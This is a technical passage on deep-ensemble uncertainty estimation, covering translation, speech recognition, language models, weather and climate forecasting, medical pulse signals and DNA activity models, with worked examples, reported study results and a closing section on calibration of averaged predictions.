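Both ensembles beat a single network, and token averaging did slightly better than sentence averaging throughout. Malinin and Gales suggest that this is because the search for the best output proceeds token by token. But token averaging also gave a lower NLL on the correct transcripts (0.48 against 0.58 for the harder speech), and computing that score involves no search. The shifting weights may explain more of the difference, since a sentence average that relies on one or two members loses much of the benefit of having six.

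Ensembles of four to six translation models, or two to three speech models, gave most of the improvement in BLEU, word error rate and NLL, so five is a reasonable number for prediction here too. The uncertainty results below come from the full ensembles of ten translation models and six speech models.

Unlike sentence-level methods, token averaging requires all members to run side by side and to provide their probabilities, which many commercial language models don't do. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, describe an alternative that needs only finished texts. Each model writes several candidate outputs, and the program selects the candidate most similar on average to the others. It measures similarity instead of counting identical texts because longer samples rarely match word for word.

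With five models and 20 candidates each, comparing every candidate with every other takes 100², or 10,000, comparisons. Comparing candidates only within each model and adding up the results takes 5 × 20², or 2,000. Token averaging produces a single set of 20 candidates, so it takes 20², or 400. Daheim and colleagues found that performance improved as the combined models' predictions became more diverse, and that the similarity score was also useful for deciding when to give no answer.

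### Estimating entropy from a few outputs

The simplest way to estimate the entropy of the pooled prediction is to sample sentences from the ensemble and average −ln p̄(sentence), where p̄ is the pooled probability. In the example with a single model and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each sample of AA contributes 0.211 nats, AB 2.408 and BB 4.605. The average over many samples approaches 0.650, but the average over a handful can easily be 0.2 or 1.5.

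The chain rule gives a steadier estimate by adding up the entropy over all possible next tokens at each step of a sampled sentence. In this example, any single sample gives exactly 0.650 because the entropy at each step doesn't depend on the earlier tokens. In general it does, so some noise remains.

Amini and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the KL divergence between two language models. The step-by-step estimate is right on average, is never noisier than plain sampling, and needs no extra computation. Plain sampling can also produce a negative estimate, although KL divergence cannot be negative. They compared GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews, and the step-by-step estimate was the most stable of those they tried.

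Longer sentences usually have more total entropy just because they contain more tokens. Malinin and Gales therefore divide each measure by the number of tokens. When they used uncertainty to find badly transcribed recordings of meetings, dividing by length raised the score of their best measure from 26.6% to 66.8%, where 100% is a perfect ranking.

Translation programs mostly use beam search rather than random sampling. Beam search extends several partial sentences at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step, typically five for translation. It produces each final sentence only once, however probable it is, so the uncertainty estimate needs explicit weights for the sentences. Malinin and Gales make the weights proportional to p̄(sentence)^(1/T), where T is a temperature. With two sentences, one 100 times as probable as the other, the weights are 99% and 1% at T = 1 but 61% and 39%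 at T = 10.

For detecting unfamiliar inputs, T = 10 worked better for translation and T = 1 worked better for speech. The researchers' untested guess is that lower-ranked translations may carry useful information because a sentence can have several good translations, whereas a recording has one correct transcript.

### Reverse mutual information

Disagreement between members is harder to estimate from the ensemble's outputs than total entropy is. Mutual information measures this disagreement as the average of KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) over the members, and each term is an average over sentences sampled from member m. An exact estimate therefore needs separate samples from every member, in addition to the ensemble's own output.

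A common shortcut adds up the token-level mutual information along the ensemble's output. This takes almost no extra computation, because the ensemble has already computed every member's probabilities at each step. But it uses contexts generated by the ensemble rather than those each member would have generated on its own, so the estimate doesn't converge to the true sequence-level value, however many sentences one samples.

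Malinin and Gales proposed reversing the divergence:

reverse mutual information = (1/M) Σ KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ)

Every term is now an average over sentences drawn from the pooled prediction, and the ensemble already generates these sentences. The value for each output is the log of the pooled probability minus the average of the members' log probabilities. With token averaging, the output AA in the five-member example gives ln 0.336 − (3 ln 0.81 + 2 ln 0.01)/5 = 0.88 nats. The average over all four possible outputs is 0.977 nats, or 0.489 per token.

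Reverse mutual information equals the average KL divergence over all pairs of members minus mutual information, so here it is 0.844 − 0.355 = 0.489 nats per token. Like the pairwise measure, it has no upper limit, and it becomes very large when a member gives almost no probability to an outcome that is likely under the ensemble as a whole. Subtracting it from total uncertainty doesn't leave the members' average entropy, so it cannot replace mutual information in the split.

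### Finding bad translations and transcripts

A translation service might want to send its worst outputs to a human. Malinin and Gales simulated this by replacing outputs with correct versions, starting with the most uncertain. Their score is 100% if the quality of the whole set improves as fast as under a perfect ranking, and 0% if it improves no faster than under a random one. The table gives results for token averaging, using only the ensemble's best output for each input.

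| Test data | Total uncertainty, from the output's probability | Total uncertainty, from the chain rule | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information, from the output's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear speech | 65.9% | 61.2% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Audiobooks, harder speech | 71.7% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 64.8% |
| Meetings | 66.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 63.5% |
| English–German | 45.8% | 28.1% | 27.3% | 28.9% |
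| English–French | 39.0% | 25.9% | 29.8% | 32.4% |

Total uncertainty did best on every data set, as one would expect when errors come from both noisy or ambiguous inputs and gaps in what the networks have learned. Using the probability of the actual output also worked better than using the steadier chain-rule estimate. The entropy at each step includes all the tokens the ensemble didn't choose, which are of little help in judging the ones it did. The difference was largest in translation, where there are more reasonable alternatives at each step.

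The lower scores for translation may not mean that the uncertainty estimates are worse. A good translation can share few words with the reference and get a low BLEU score. If the ensemble correctly assigned it low uncertainty, the test counts that estimate as a failure. Malinin and Gales suggest comparing the estimates with human judgements of quality instead, which would cost more.

They also tried to find individual wrong tokens, but only in speech, because a translation can put correct words in a different order from the reference. In clear speech, 3.8% of the tokens were wrong, so a random ranking would have an area under the precision-recall curve of about 3.8%. The pooled probability of the chosen token scored 36.3% on this measure, the entropy of the pooled prediction 34.7% and mutual information 32.7%. An ordinary confidence score again worked best, though averaging over the ensemble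 may have improved it.

### The English–German system that copied French

Disagreement was much more useful for spotting inputs unlike the training data. For speech, this was easy with any measure. The six recognizers separated French speech from English audiobooks with an AUROC of at least 99.7% under token averaging, and most measures scored between 95% and 98% on recordings of English meetings. A recording contains the speaker's accent, background noise and other features that can make it look unfamiliar, whereas a translation system receives only a string of tokens.

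Malinin and Gales tested whether the English–German ensemble's uncertainty was higher for transcripts of spoken English, English sentences with shuffled tokens, and French and German sentences than for ordinary English news. The table shows AUROC, where 50% is chance, using all five sentences from beam search at T = 10. The two chain-rule columns and the mutual information column add up token-level values, and the last column uses whole-sentence probabilities.

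| System | Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty, chain rule | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information, chain rule | Reverse mutual information, whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Spoken English | 66.0% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 75.0% |
| English–German | Shuffled English | 82.9% | 96.7% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| English–German | French | 27.1% | 65.2% | 74.8% | 79.6% |
| English–German | German | 40.8% | 76.1% | 82.1% | 89.2% |
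| English–French | French | 57.2% | 88.1% | 90.4% | 94.8% |
| English–French | German | 13.1% | 38.9% | 45.4% | 67.8% |

An AUROC of 27.1% means that the ensemble was usually more confident about French than about the English it had learned to translate. The researchers examined the outputs and found that the networks were copying the foreign text, token by token, with high confidence. Once a network has copied the first few words, the input determines every word that follows, so the entropy is lower than for an English sentence, which has many possible translations.

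A second test supports this explanation. The researchers fixed the output text in advance and measured the probabilities the networks assigned to it. When the input was German and the output was its English translation, which rules out copying, the English–German ensemble's total uncertainty detected the German input with an AUROC of 98.3%. When the same German text was both input and output, the AUROC fell to 22.4%, while reverse mutual information still reached 67.1%. The networks react strongly to a foreign language as long as they cannot copy it.

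Reverse mutual information performs better because the members are all confident but to different degrees, and it captures those differences. Still, it did not fully solve the problem. For German input to the English–French system, mutual information and the chain-rule version of reverse mutual information both scored below chance, and the best score was 67.8%. German is entirely foreign to this system, unlike French, which is its output language. The researchers conclude that copying can compromise every measure, and that it would be better to stop the networks from copying.

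Much of the last column's advantage came from including the lower-ranked sentences from the search. With only the top sentence, the same measure scored 39.2% instead of 67.8% for German input to the English–French system, and 76.0% instead of 89.2% on the English–German one. The lower-ranked sentences presumably contain some tokens that are not copies, which the members disagree about more. The temperature of 10, which gives these sentences more weight, came from experiments on the same kind of detection, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic.

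French input to the English–German system was also the only case where dividing by length lowered the scores. Without the division, total uncertainty scored 63.7% instead of 27.1%, and reverse mutual information 87.7% instead of 79.6%. A longer sentence gives the ensemble members more chances to fail to copy a token. They disagree sharply at such a token, and dividing by the sentence's length reduces the effect of that disagreement on the sentence's uncertainty estimate.

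Earlier researchers had used simpler measures of disagreement, and some of these did as well on copied text. The variance across members of the output's log probability, not normalized by length, reached 89.4% for French input to the English–German system. On spoken English it reached only 66.5%, far below reverse mutual information. Comparing the members' translations with each other by BLEU gave only 46.8% on French and 36.1% on German. If every member copies the input, their outputs are nearly identical and only the probabilities differ.

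Malinin and Gales also built an ensemble from ten snapshots of a single English–German training run. It was consistently worse than an ensemble of ten separate runs, though often only slightly. On copied text, where disagreement matters most, its best scores were six to seven points lower.

### Translation with five members

*Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (Fathullah, Xia and Gales, 2023) used ensembles of five translation networks. For English–German, each network had 61 million weights, and the ensemble raised BLEU from 25.9 to 26.7. For English–Russian, each network had 271 million weights and was trained on 58 million sentence pairs, and the ensemble raised BLEU from 26.3 to 26.8.

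The ensembles had to distinguish news from unfamiliar texts. These texts were all in English, so they differed from the training data less obviously than French or shuffled words would have.

| Unfamiliar text | English–German, total uncertainty | English–German, mutual information | English–Russian, total uncertainty | English–Russian, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summaries | 48.0% | 61.9% | 39.3% | 53.2% |
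| Comments from Reddit | 64.5% | 63.7% | 70.8% | 69.0% |
| Wikipedia articles about Kyoto | 30.1% | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.3% |

Mutual information was clearly better than total uncertainty on the medical and Wikipedia texts, but four of its six scores were below 63% and one was below chance. Using only five members might have contributed, since five give a noisier measure of disagreement than ten, but Fathullah and colleagues found that sentence length was a cause. Translation networks become more confident as they get further into a sentence, so longer outputs have lower uncertainty even after dividing by length. The medical and Wikipedia texts contain longer sentences than news does, which makes them look more familiar than they are.

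The researchers improved some of the five-member ensemble's detection results without further training. For each token, they fitted a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, to the five members' raw scores before the softmax. They then drew many new sets of scores from it to simulate more members. For the English–German system, the mutual information of these simulated members detected medical texts with an AUROC of 72.1% instead of 61.9%, and Wikipedia articles with 55.4% instead of 44.0%. But on Reddit comments, the AUROC dropped from 63.7% to 56.1%. The researchers don't fully understand why the method helps where it does.

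*Shifts* (2021), a benchmark for models whose inputs change after training, also tests an ensemble of three networks on English–Russian translation. BLEU was nearly ten points lower on Reddit comments full of slang and spelling mistakes than on news. The ensemble scored about half a point higher than a single network on both kinds of text, so averaging did little to make up for the unfamiliar language. Its total uncertainty separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 80.1%, compared with 79.2% for a single network.

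### Token-level disagreement in language models

Large language models generate text the same way translation systems do, so the token-level formulas apply to them too. Training five of them is rarely affordable, so people often use small variations of one model instead. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) keeps one language model frozen and adds several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Each adapter, combined with the frozen model, counts as one ensemble member.

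Any of the adapters can write the text, but all of them score every token in it. The mutual information at each position measures how much they disagree there. They must score the same text because, if each adapter continued its own draft, the twelfth token of one draft could not be compared with the twelfth token of another.

An average over a whole answer can hide a single uncertain decision. If the members disagree by 0.5 nats on one token out of fifty and agree on the rest, the average is only 0.01 nats. Such an imbalance may be common. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* cites experiments on eight language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, in which a procedure that pauses when entropy is high paused at only 4% to 12% of the tokens.

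In text, as in the image experiments, the members' average entropy includes some epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a calibrated language model's average entropy equals its average loss. Part of that loss comes from the model's failure to learn what the context reveals about the next token. They have good evidence that language models are well calibrated, since recalibrating 45 versions of existing models lowered the loss by less than 0.34%.

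### Disagreement about meaning

Two members can also disagree on how to word the same fact. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that might write either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital". Its token probabilities make it look uncertain, although both sentences give the same answer. Gillis and Trappenberg write in their survey that token probabilities mix linguistic variation with uncertainty about meaning.

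Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, samples several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong to the same group if a separate language model classifies each as implying the other. The entropy over the groups then measures uncertainty about meaning rather than wording.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, extended this to several language models by sorting all their answers into shared groups and applying the usual split. The average semantic entropy of the models is the aleatoric part, and their average KL divergence from the pooled distribution is the epistemic part. If three models answer "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10%, and two do the reverse, the aleatoric part is 0.325 nats and the epistemic part is 0.355 nats. These are the same values as for single tokens, however the models phrase their answers.

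One study tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama, Qwen and Mistral) on 200 trivia questions. The sum of average semantic entropy and disagreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 77.2%, compared with 68.7% for average semantic entropy alone and 71.6% for disagreement alone. With only Llama and Qwen, the sum scored 68.3% and average semantic entropy 67.0%.

This is weak evidence because, with 200 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of around four points. The gain also disappeared in a more practical test, in which the models answered only the 80% of questions they were most certain about. Accuracy with three models was then 39.4% for both the sum and average semantic entropy.

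A larger study, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026), used five language models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. Because the models differ in training data and design, they are not a deep ensemble in the usual sense. The researchers chose different models because slightly altered copies of one model would be too alike to disagree when that model is wrong.

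Their method needs only the text of the answers and a program that rates how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1:

- aleatoric uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among one model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of the ensemble's models
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.9 to each other but only 0.4 to the ensemble's answers, its aleatoric uncertainty is 0.1 and its epistemic uncertainty is 0.5. The model gives the same answer every time while others answer differently. This is dangerous because, if the answer is wrong, asking the model again will not expose the error. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, pooled over ten tasks, Hamidieh and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty was significantly higher for the wrong ones.

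The estimate of total uncertainty used two answers from each of the five models, and the estimate of the aleatoric part alone used ten answers from one model, so both used ten answers. Total uncertainty had the higher average AUROC on every task. The largest gains were 15 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, 14 points on questions asked in conversation and 13 points on German–English translation. Answering only the 80% of HotpotQA questions with the lowest total uncertainty gave an accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 66.2% when the questions were selected by one model's consistency.

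The method also improved AUROC for two larger commercial models on a set of short factual questions. It rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not far above chance. Another language model judged which answers were correct, so some labels may be wrong.

Disagreement alone was a poor guide to which answers were correct when the models had different strengths. On AmbigQA, a set of partly ambiguous questions, the 80% of answers with the least disagreement were 53.2% accurate, compared with 59.5% when answers were selected by one model's consistency. If only one model answers correctly, the other four models' wrong answers make the correct one look doubtful. Across the tasks, disagreement worked best where the models tended to get the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.72.

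It also worked badly for summaries, because two good summaries of an article can emphasize different things. Here models disagree because the task allows more than one good answer, which most people would call aleatoric uncertainty. The similarity score removes differences in wording but cannot distinguish a wrong answer from a second right one.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* describes a related approach that reverses the interpretation of the split. A program asks one model several clarified versions of a question, instead of asking several models the same question. For example, "Who won the cup in 1998?" might become a question about football and another about ice hockey. The formula for mutual information is unchanged, but the answers differ because the original question was ambiguous, so the disagreement counts as aleatoric. The uncertainty that remains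 once the question is clear counts as epistemic.

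## Forecasts, physiological signals and DNA

A translation ensemble can take a whole sentence from one model or combine the models at every token. The same choice arises in numerical forecasting when a model's output becomes its next input, and it can more than double the width of the forecast.

### Running a forecast forward

Suppose five networks predict tomorrow's change in the number of occupied hospital beds. Whatever today's number is, their means are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and each network predicts a variance of 4. The variance of the means is 2, so the total variance for tomorrow is 4 + 2 = 6.

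To forecast two weeks ahead, a program draws a daily change from one network's predicted normal distribution, adds it to today's value, feeds the result back in and repeats until day fourteen. Many runs give a distribution for each day. The random draws carry the aleatoric uncertainty forward, but the epistemic uncertainty depends on whether the program keeps the same network throughout a run.

If it does, the network's error points the same way every day and accumulates. After two weeks the five means are −28, −14, 0, 14 and 28, which have a variance of 392. The noise adds 14 × 4 = 56, for a total of 448. If the program instead picks a network at random each day, the errors largely cancel and the total is only 14 × 6 = 84. The standard deviation is 21 beds with a fixed network and 9 with a changing one. For a forecast T days ahead in this example,

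variance with a fixed network = T × noise + T² × disagreement

variance with a changing network = T × (noise + disagreement)

Keeping the same network throughout a run usually represents epistemic uncertainty better than switching networks daily. If the true average change is constant but unknown, a forecast that is too high today will also be too high tomorrow. Keeping the same network also allows the usual variance split on any day, using the mean and variance of each network's own runs. When networks change daily, every run mixes all five, so there are no separate averages to compare.

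Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, described both options for controlling simulated robots. They trained five networks to predict how a robot's state changes after each action, giving each network its own bootstrap sample of the data. To choose an action, their program forecast the results of many action sequences, took the first action of the best one and planned again. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, their method needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization. Both methods learn to act without predicting the robot's motion.

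Chua and colleagues found that five networks were enough in all their experiments. But their planner used only the average reward over the runs, so its success doesn't show that the two uncertainty estimates were accurate. They also warned that a network's variance output can take arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs and disrupt planning. This is especially likely in long forecasts, because a run can drift into states that the training data never covered.

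An ensemble can also count the same uncertainty twice in long forecasts. Each network learns to estimate noise from the gaps between its predictions and the observed values, and those gaps include the network's own errors. When data are scarce, the noise estimate therefore includes some epistemic uncertainty, which the disagreement between networks then adds to the total again.

In *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) tried to prevent this double counting. They trained an ensemble of recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, to forecast whole trajectories. They then trained another network to model the distribution of the difference between the observed trajectory and the forecast of a randomly chosen member. They tested the method on a simulated arm pushing a ball and a simulated drone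 carrying an unknown weight. In 250 situations per task, the method estimated the probability of reaching a target in time. The table shows Brier scores, here the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

| Task | Ensemble plus noise network | Similar noise network without an ensemble | One-step network with bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, more data | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
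| Arm, a tenth of the data | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Drone, more data | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, less data | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

A constant answer of 50% would score 0.25, so the two alternatives were weak baselines. The results also support the forecasts more than they support the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the squared gaps of individual members are on average at least as large as those of the ensemble's mean. A noise estimate based on a single member's gap therefore still includes that member's error.

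### Noise that looks like disagreement

Reading epistemic uncertainty from the networks' averages has a further difficulty. After many steps, a program usually has to estimate each network's mean by averaging a limited number of runs. An average of n runs misses the network's true mean by a squared distance of noise variance/n on average, so the averages differ even if the networks agree perfectly:

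expected spread between networks = true spread + noise variance / n

Here "spread" is the variance of the networks' averages, multiplied by M/(M − 1) to correct for the small number of networks. In the hospital example, the noise variance after two weeks is 56. With ten runs each, five identical networks would show a spread of 5.6 from noise alone.

Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, a study where the effect is large. They compared five AI climate models with five conventional ones based on physical equations. The models have different designs, so they don't form a deep ensemble, but the arithmetic is the same. They used five runs of each model for the comparison between models. The noise is the atmosphere's natural variability, which makes runs of one model differ when they start from slightly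 different conditions.

The table gives variances of monthly land temperature, in squared degrees Celsius. The last column is the measured spread minus a fifth of the noise variance.

| Models | Noise within models | Measured spread between models | Spread after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.37 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Physical | 2.84 | 2.18 | 1.61 |
| AI, with the sea surface 2 °C warmer | 2.60 | 1.42 | 0.90 |

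Noise alone would produce nearly two thirds of the AI models' apparent disagreement. Landsberg and colleagues report that correcting for this noise doesn't change their main conclusion, that the AI models disagree less than the physical ones. The correction widens the gap from a factor of three to six. Each AI model would need about 90 runs to reduce the noise's contribution to a tenth of the corrected spread.

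Smaller disagreement didn't mean better uncertainty estimates. The AI models were all trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Compared with ERA5, their combined temperature range was slightly too narrow, and the physical models' range was too wide.

Warming the sea surface took the AI models outside their training data, and their corrected spread more than tripled. The size of this increase is uncertain because it depends heavily on which models are included. Two of the AI models that Landsberg and colleagues examined, including one of the five in the table, simulated cooling over much of the land when the sea warmed.

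### A weather model with four networks

Google DeepMind's weather model FGN, described in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), represents epistemic uncertainty with four networks trained from different random starts. It represents aleatoric uncertainty by giving each network 32 new random numbers at every six-hour step. These numbers adjust the network's internal layers in the same way for every location, so one draw changes the weather across the globe coherently. Independent noise at each location would produce implausible, patchy weather.

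The same network makes all 60 steps of a 15-day forecast. Each of the four networks produces 14 runs, for a total of 56. Estimating epistemic uncertainty from the networks' averages would still require subtracting a fourteenth of the noise variance. Because the runs are grouped by network, Alet and colleagues scored the forecast without the usual corrections for a limited number of runs, which assume that all 56 are independent.

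In tests on 2023 weather, FGN had a better continuous ranked probability score, a measure of the whole forecast distribution, than GenCast, DeepMind's previous model, for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. The average improvement was 6.5%. FGN predicted tropical cyclone tracks three to five and a half days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did with one day less lead time. The spread of FGN's runs also matched the size of its errors at all lead times.

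Combining networks probably doesn't account for most of this lead. A smaller version of FGN with one network outperformed GenCast in nearly all comparisons, even though it wasn't trained on multi-step forecasts. This suggests that the way FGN injects noise matters more.

During development, one of the four networks produced some unstable forecasts. Alet and colleagues discovered this by checking how the variation in a year of forecasts was split between large and small spatial scales, and they replaced the network with one trained from another seed. Replacing it is sensible for a weather service, but it slightly changes what the disagreement among the networks means, because they no longer represent all the networks that training could have produced.

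### El Niño as the climate changes

El Niño is a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world, and La Niña is its cold counterpart. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) used deep ensembles to forecast which of four phases, from La Niña to El Niño, the Pacific would be in during each of the next 24 months. The inputs were three months of sea temperatures, ocean heat and winds. Each network predicts all 24 months at once, so earlier predictions are not fed into later ones and there is no need to average sampled runs.

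The data came from a climate model that simulated the years 1850 to 2100 many times under the same greenhouse-gas scenario. This gave McAfee and Barnes known outcomes for a future climate. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks each, one on data up to 1949, one up to 2024 and one up to 2098, and tested all three on simulations kept out of training.

For the early period, the aleatoric estimate (the members' average entropy) matched what climate scientists know about El Niño. It rose with lead time and was high for forecasts that spanned the northern spring, when the Pacific is hard to predict. For forecasts more than a year ahead, it was lower for those starting from El Niño than from La Niña, because the change from El Niño to La Niña is more predictable than the reverse.

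McAfee and Barnes measured disagreement by adding the variances, across members, of the four phases' probabilities. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, this sum equals the amount by which averaging the members' probabilities improves the Brier score (summed over the phases). The sum was smaller in ensembles trained on more years, as expected of epistemic uncertainty.

From about 2040 onwards in the simulations, the ensemble members disagreed more at all lead times and their predictions became worse. Disagreement rose most in the two ensembles that had not trained on the future climate. The aleatoric estimate rose for forecasts up to about six months ahead but fell slightly for those more than about ten months ahead, even though these also became less accurate. Averaged over all lead times, the aleatoric estimate hardly changed, so on its own it would have given almost no warning that the predictions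 were getting worse.

The shift in the inputs was fairly subtle because McAfee and Barnes had subtracted the average warming, leaving mainly changes in how strongly temperatures, ocean heat and winds vary. This makes it more impressive that the networks' disagreement rose, but the disagreement was a poor guide to the size of the errors. It rose by similar amounts whichever phase the forecast started from, although forecasts that started from La Niña deteriorated most. It also cannot reveal a change in how the Pacific responds to inputs that resemble the training data.

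Adding members beyond 10 to 20 didn't noticeably improve the predictions, and the main findings also held for ensembles of ten. But all the data came from a single climate model, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in the real Pacific.

The aleatoric estimate also failed to respond in a test on jet engines. For *Ensemble Neural Networks for Remaining Useful Life (RUL) Prediction* (2023), Srinivasan, Andresen and Holst trained 15 recurrent networks to predict how many more operating cycles an engine would last. All the training engines ran under one operating condition and had one type of fault. On engines that ran under six conditions, disagreement among the networks rose sharply, but the aleatoric estimate stayed in its usual range. The networks had learned how noisy the training engines were and gave similar noise estimates for the new ones.

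The networks disagreed only slightly more on engines that had an additional type of fault but ran under the familiar operating condition. Srinivasan and colleagues take this to mean that the predictions for these engines can be trusted, but they don't report their accuracy separately. The small rise could also mean that the networks treat the new fault like the old one.

### Pulse signals from new patients

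In medicine, an unfamiliar input may be a recording from a new patient. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* compares eight methods on pulse signals from optical sensors. One task is to estimate blood pressure from ten seconds of signal. One version of the test uses recordings from patients who also appear in the training data, and the other uses recordings from 144 new patients.

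The table shows results for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings, using the larger of the study's two network designs. The calibration error is the average relative gap between the predicted and actual sizes of the errors.

| Method | Average error, known patients | Average error, new patients | Calibration error, known patients | Calibration error, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
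| One network | 9.3 mmHg | 12.4 mmHg | 13.3% | 10.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 runs | 8.4 mmHg | 12.5 mmHg | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 8.6 mmHg | 12.3 mmHg | 10.3% | 4.1% |

For known patients, Monte Carlo dropout had lower average and calibration errors than the ensemble. With the smaller network design, the two had equal average errors, but the ensemble had a lower calibration error (2.5% compared with 8.5%). For new patients, the three methods were about equally accurate, and the ensemble's uncertainty was the best calibrated in the table. Its one-standard-deviation intervals contained the true pressure 68% of the time, which matches the expected rate.

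The ensemble's large uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, but its predictions are so imprecise that a doctor would learn little about a patient's blood pressure from them. Predicting the training patients' median pressure for every new patient would give an average error of 14.9 mmHg, only 2.6 mmHg more than the ensemble's.

The other task is to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 25-second recordings from a wrist sensor. The larger design's five-member ensemble ranked recordings slightly better than a single network (AUROC of 86% versus 84%). It also lowered the average NLL from 1.17 to 0.97, but always predicting 50% would score 0.69. The ensemble was therefore often confidently wrong, although recalibration lowered its NLL to about 0.69.

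Most of the loss came from patients with atrial fibrillation. The ensemble correctly classified 88% of the recordings without the condition but only 61% of those with it, and its NLL was 0.37 on the first group and 1.98 on the second. The test set had over 15,000 recordings, but they came from only 24 people, five of whom did not have atrial fibrillation. Small differences between methods could therefore reflect the peculiarities of a few people.

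No method was best throughout. The researchers had expected separately trained networks to give better uncertainty estimates than dropout, but the atrial fibrillation results did not show this. The study used only one dropout rate and one ensemble size, so other settings might change the ranking.

### Five readings of the same DNA

DNA models have a similar gap between their training data and what researchers want them to predict. The network Basenji2 takes a stretch of 131,072 DNA letters and predicts measurements of its activity, such as how strongly a cell uses the genes in it. It learns from the reference genome, a standard human sequence that doesn't contain the differences between people, but researchers want to use such models to predict the effects of those differences.

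Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*, trained five copies of Basenji2 that differed only in their random seeds. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a variant (a difference in the DNA letters) increases a gene's activity. Calculating the exact probability of an increase from the five networks' distributions was impractical, so they counted how many networks predicted one. This count is a coarse measure of disagreement and gives no separate estimate of the noise.

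The networks' predictions mostly agreed on parts of the reference genome held out of training. For a typical type of measurement, all five correctly classified more than 80% of the sequences as active or inactive. However, most sequences are inactive, and the results were worse for active ones. The table compares active sequences at the starts of genes with variants likely to affect a gene's activity.

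| Question | All five right | All five wrong | Networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this gene start active? (active ones only) | about 60% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Does this variant raise or lower activity? | 29% | 16% | 55% |

The variant predictions were not pure guesses, since five networks guessing at random would disagree on 94% of variants, not 55%. The disagreement rate also depends on the number of networks, because one differing prediction is enough to count as disagreement. If each network independently had a 90% chance of predicting the more common direction, five would disagree on 41% of variants and ten on 65%.

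Agreement among the networks was only a moderate sign of accuracy. When all five predicted the same direction for a variant's effect, they were right about 65% of the time. They agreed more often on variants with large predicted effects, as one would expect, because a small error can reverse the sign of a small effect.

Bajwa and colleagues also applied the five networks to the genomes of 421 people. For each of 3,259 genes, they tested how each network's predictions correlated with the gene's actual activity across people. For 67% of the genes, the correlation was positive for some networks and negative for others. Averaging the five networks' predictions did not perform substantially better than using one network.

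Earlier researchers had found similar contradictions between the predictions of DNA models with different designs. Copies of a single design also make contradictory predictions, so the design is probably not the main cause. In the genes with the most disagreement, the five networks often based their predictions on different variants, many of which affected only one network's predictions. The reference genome apparently doesn't determine the effects of these variants, so the predictions vary with the seed.

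## Calibration of the pooled prediction

Networks can all agree and still be wrong, as the DNA predictions showed, so users need calibrated pooled probabilities. Averaging makes the pooled prediction less confident, which can improve or worsen calibration.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

Averaging the predictions of calibrated networks can produce an underconfident forecast. Suppose two networks forecast rain in a town where it rains on half of all days. Each gives a probability of rain of either 80% or 20% and favors the correct outcome on 80% of days, so both are perfectly calibrated. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of days: both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. When they agree, the average is still 80% or 20%, but the outcome they favor occurs on 64/68, or 94%, of those days. On the remaining days the average is 50%, which matches the frequency of rain.

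If the same networks instead give 94% and 6% while still being right on only 80% of days, they are overconfident. When they agree, the pool gives 94% and is right 94% of the time. When they disagree, it gives 50% as before, so the pool is perfectly calibrated even though both members are overconfident.

Real networks share many of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived its size for yes-or-no outcomes, whatever the overlap. They measure overconfidence as a forecast's average squared error minus the error it would have if its own probabilities were correct, which is p(1 − p) for a forecast of p. A calibrated forecaster scores zero and an underconfident one scores below zero. For equally weighted members,

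overconfidence of the pool = average overconfidence of the members − 2 × variance of the members' probabilities

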